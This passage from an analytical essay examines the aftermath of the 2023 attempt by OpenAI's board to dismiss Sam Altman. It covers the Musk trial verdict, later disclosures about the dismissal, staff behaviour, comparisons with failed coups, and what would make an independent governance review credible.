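Because of the time limit, the jurors never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped. Nobody had asked them whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, though many witnesses discussed it. Neither Altman nor the old board can fairly cite the verdict as vindication.

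It did end a threat to Altman's job, since Musk had asked the court to remove him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, was still on track to sell shares to the public.

### Whether disclosure restored the old board's standing

Much more evidence about the dismissal is public now than in November 2023. Among journalists and commentators, it has strengthened the old board's case against Altman more than it has improved the board's reputation for competence. The New Yorker drew on Sutskever's memos, more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes and over 100 interviews. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) shows how far the magazine's allegations about Altman spread. But Amodei runs a competitor, and Marcus was already a critic of OpenAI. In *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros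 Say* (Atkins, 2026), experts attribute the failed dismissal to poor governance rather than bad legal advice.

The view that the directors had staged a coup also persisted. Hetzner thought complaints by Leike and others made Toner's account harder to dismiss as bitterness, but still called her a "ringleader" and the four directors "plotters".

There is much less evidence about the staff. Answering Toner in May 2024, Taylor said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. They asked the previous November, before hearing any of the details, so the figure cannot show what they thought after learning more. Nobody seems to have surveyed them since.

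Joshua Achiam, whose financial stake in OpenAI came up at the trial, wrote during the crisis that he had at first taken seriously the possibility that the board had "a real issue" he did not know about. He soon decided that the dispute was about long-standing philosophical, personal and political differences (Achiam, 2023). After Toner's interview, he said that the old directors had meant well and did not deserve to be hated. But he still thought they had been wrong to dismiss Altman and had owed people a convincing explanation.

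In November 2023, Leike called for the directors to resign, so his later complaints about safety do not mean he endorsed what they did. In June 2026, a few weeks after the court heard her testimony that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review, Murati still defended her part in bringing him back, 凤凰网科技 reported.

Until May 2024 some former OpenAI employees also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Hetzner reports that departing staff had to agree not to disparage the company or risk losing their vested equity. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity rather than sign. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the term should never have been in its documents.

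It may now be too late for disclosure to repair the old board's standing with the staff. Most of OpenAI's several thousand employees joined after the board dismissed Altman. They could conclude that the directors were right about him, but they weren't there when staff had to decide whether to follow the board.

### Whether a failed attempt strengthens its target

Some of what happened at OpenAI fits the common assumption that a leader who survives an attempted removal comes out stronger, and that nobody will dare to try again. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left the board, and in Hetzner's words he "returned empowered". Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation describes the later board as full of his allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few employees who refused to sign the letter, says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 after he shared a memo about poor security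 with the board. The company accused him of leaking information.

But Altman may have been powerful before the dismissal. The staff and Microsoft brought him back because they already thought they needed him, so their support may explain both why the dismissal failed and why he was powerful afterwards. The AI boom would also have made the head of a leading company more powerful even if nobody had tried to dismiss him.

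A failed coup can leave a leader stronger or weaker. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Erdoğan in 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and he won wider powers in a referendum the next year. Mikhail Gorbachev returned to office after a failed coup in August 1991, but by the end of December he had resigned and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Companies provide only a handful of examples. Arthur T. Demoulas returned to Market Basket through a buyout that gave him and his three sisters control. He held about 28% and his sisters about 60%, and a board the sisters backed dismissed him eleven years later. Nvidia's reinstatement of its chief executive, covered in Scripps News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026), is too recent to draw conclusions from.

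Staff at AI companies are still organising. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition, so signing it probably carried little risk. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) provides a better example, drawing on internal Slack messages about a dispute with Brockman.

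These two examples are evidence against the idea that the failed dismissal frightened employees into silence. Neither involved removing a leader, so they do not show whether a future board would dare to dismiss Altman. No OpenAI board is known to have tried since 2023. The directors may be afraid to, or they may be satisfied with him.

### What makes a review credible

A review that would clear almost anyone does little to restore trust in the person it clears. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a chief executive was honest with the board. If a weak review would clear 95% of honest executives and 80% of dishonest ones, a clearance raises that chance only to 54%. If a thorough review would clear 90% of honest executives but only 20% of dishonest ones, a clearance raises it to 82%. An honest executive therefore has good reason to want the thorough review.

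Independence depends partly on who chooses the reviewers. Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the dismissal, which counts in their favour. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should leave would have undone that deal. A committee chosen jointly by the old and new directors would have been easier to trust. The citizens' panel in Cambridge had no such tie to either side.

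A review should cover what people are arguing about. At OpenAI, people wanted to know whether Altman had misled the directors, and the finding that his conduct did not require dismissal did not answer that question. *An OA update*, a commentary posted online around the time the review ended, argued that the review had probably been too narrow from the start to do anything but clear him. Witnesses also need protection, because they may leave out the most important parts if their chief executive might learn what they said.

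Publication lets people compare the findings with evidence that appears later. In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who co-wrote the New Yorker investigation, contrasted the WilmerHale review with the long, published reports on the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Those companies had collapsed, so they had less to lose by publishing. A company that is still in business can remove names and confidential details, but it should commit to publishing a written report before it knows the findings. If it waits for the findings and then publishes nothing, people will assume it would have published a more flattering report.

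A review also needs the power to change the result. Cambridge's panel had that power because the city kept its moratorium in force while the panel worked. By the time WilmerHale started, Altman had been back at work for over two weeks, and the committee later endorsed his rehiring. The new board could still have dismissed him, but it would have risked another revolt. If OpenAI had instead put Altman on leave under an interim chief executive whom the staff accepted, the reviewers could have reached either conclusion without removing a leader who had just returned. It is unclear whether the staff would have waited three months for the answer.
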